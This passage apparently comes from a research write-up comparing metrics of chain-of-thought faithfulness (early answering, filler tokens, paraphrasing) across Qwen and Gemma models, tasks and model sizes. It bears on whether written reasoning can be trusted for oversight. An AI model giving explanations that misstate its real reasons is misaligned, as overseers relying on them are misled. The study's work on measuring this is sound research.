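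Fact checking with the facts in the prompt is still the strongest test, because its edits look most successful. Even there, the filler tokens metric scored 0.824 for Qwen and 0.280 for Gemma. A metric that ranks faithful explanations higher in one model and unfaithful ones higher in another can't be used to compare the two models fairly. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that early answering varies so much because a truncated explanation may be unlike anything the model normally sees, a problem shared by tests based on deleting words.

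Larger models made some metrics better and others worse. With the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, paraphrasing reached 0.936 on object counting and 0.754 on fact checking, though it fell to 0.396 on analogies. On object counting, filler tokens fell from 0.330 with the smallest version to 0.084 with the largest, so they rarely scored the faithful explanation higher. This may happen because a model that already treats a countertop as a fruit changes its answer little when a sentence saying so is deleted, while deleting a sentence that contradicts the model's facts can affect the answer more. Filler tokens would then measure how much the answer depends on the written explanation, which can be low even when the explanation describes the model's reasons correctly.
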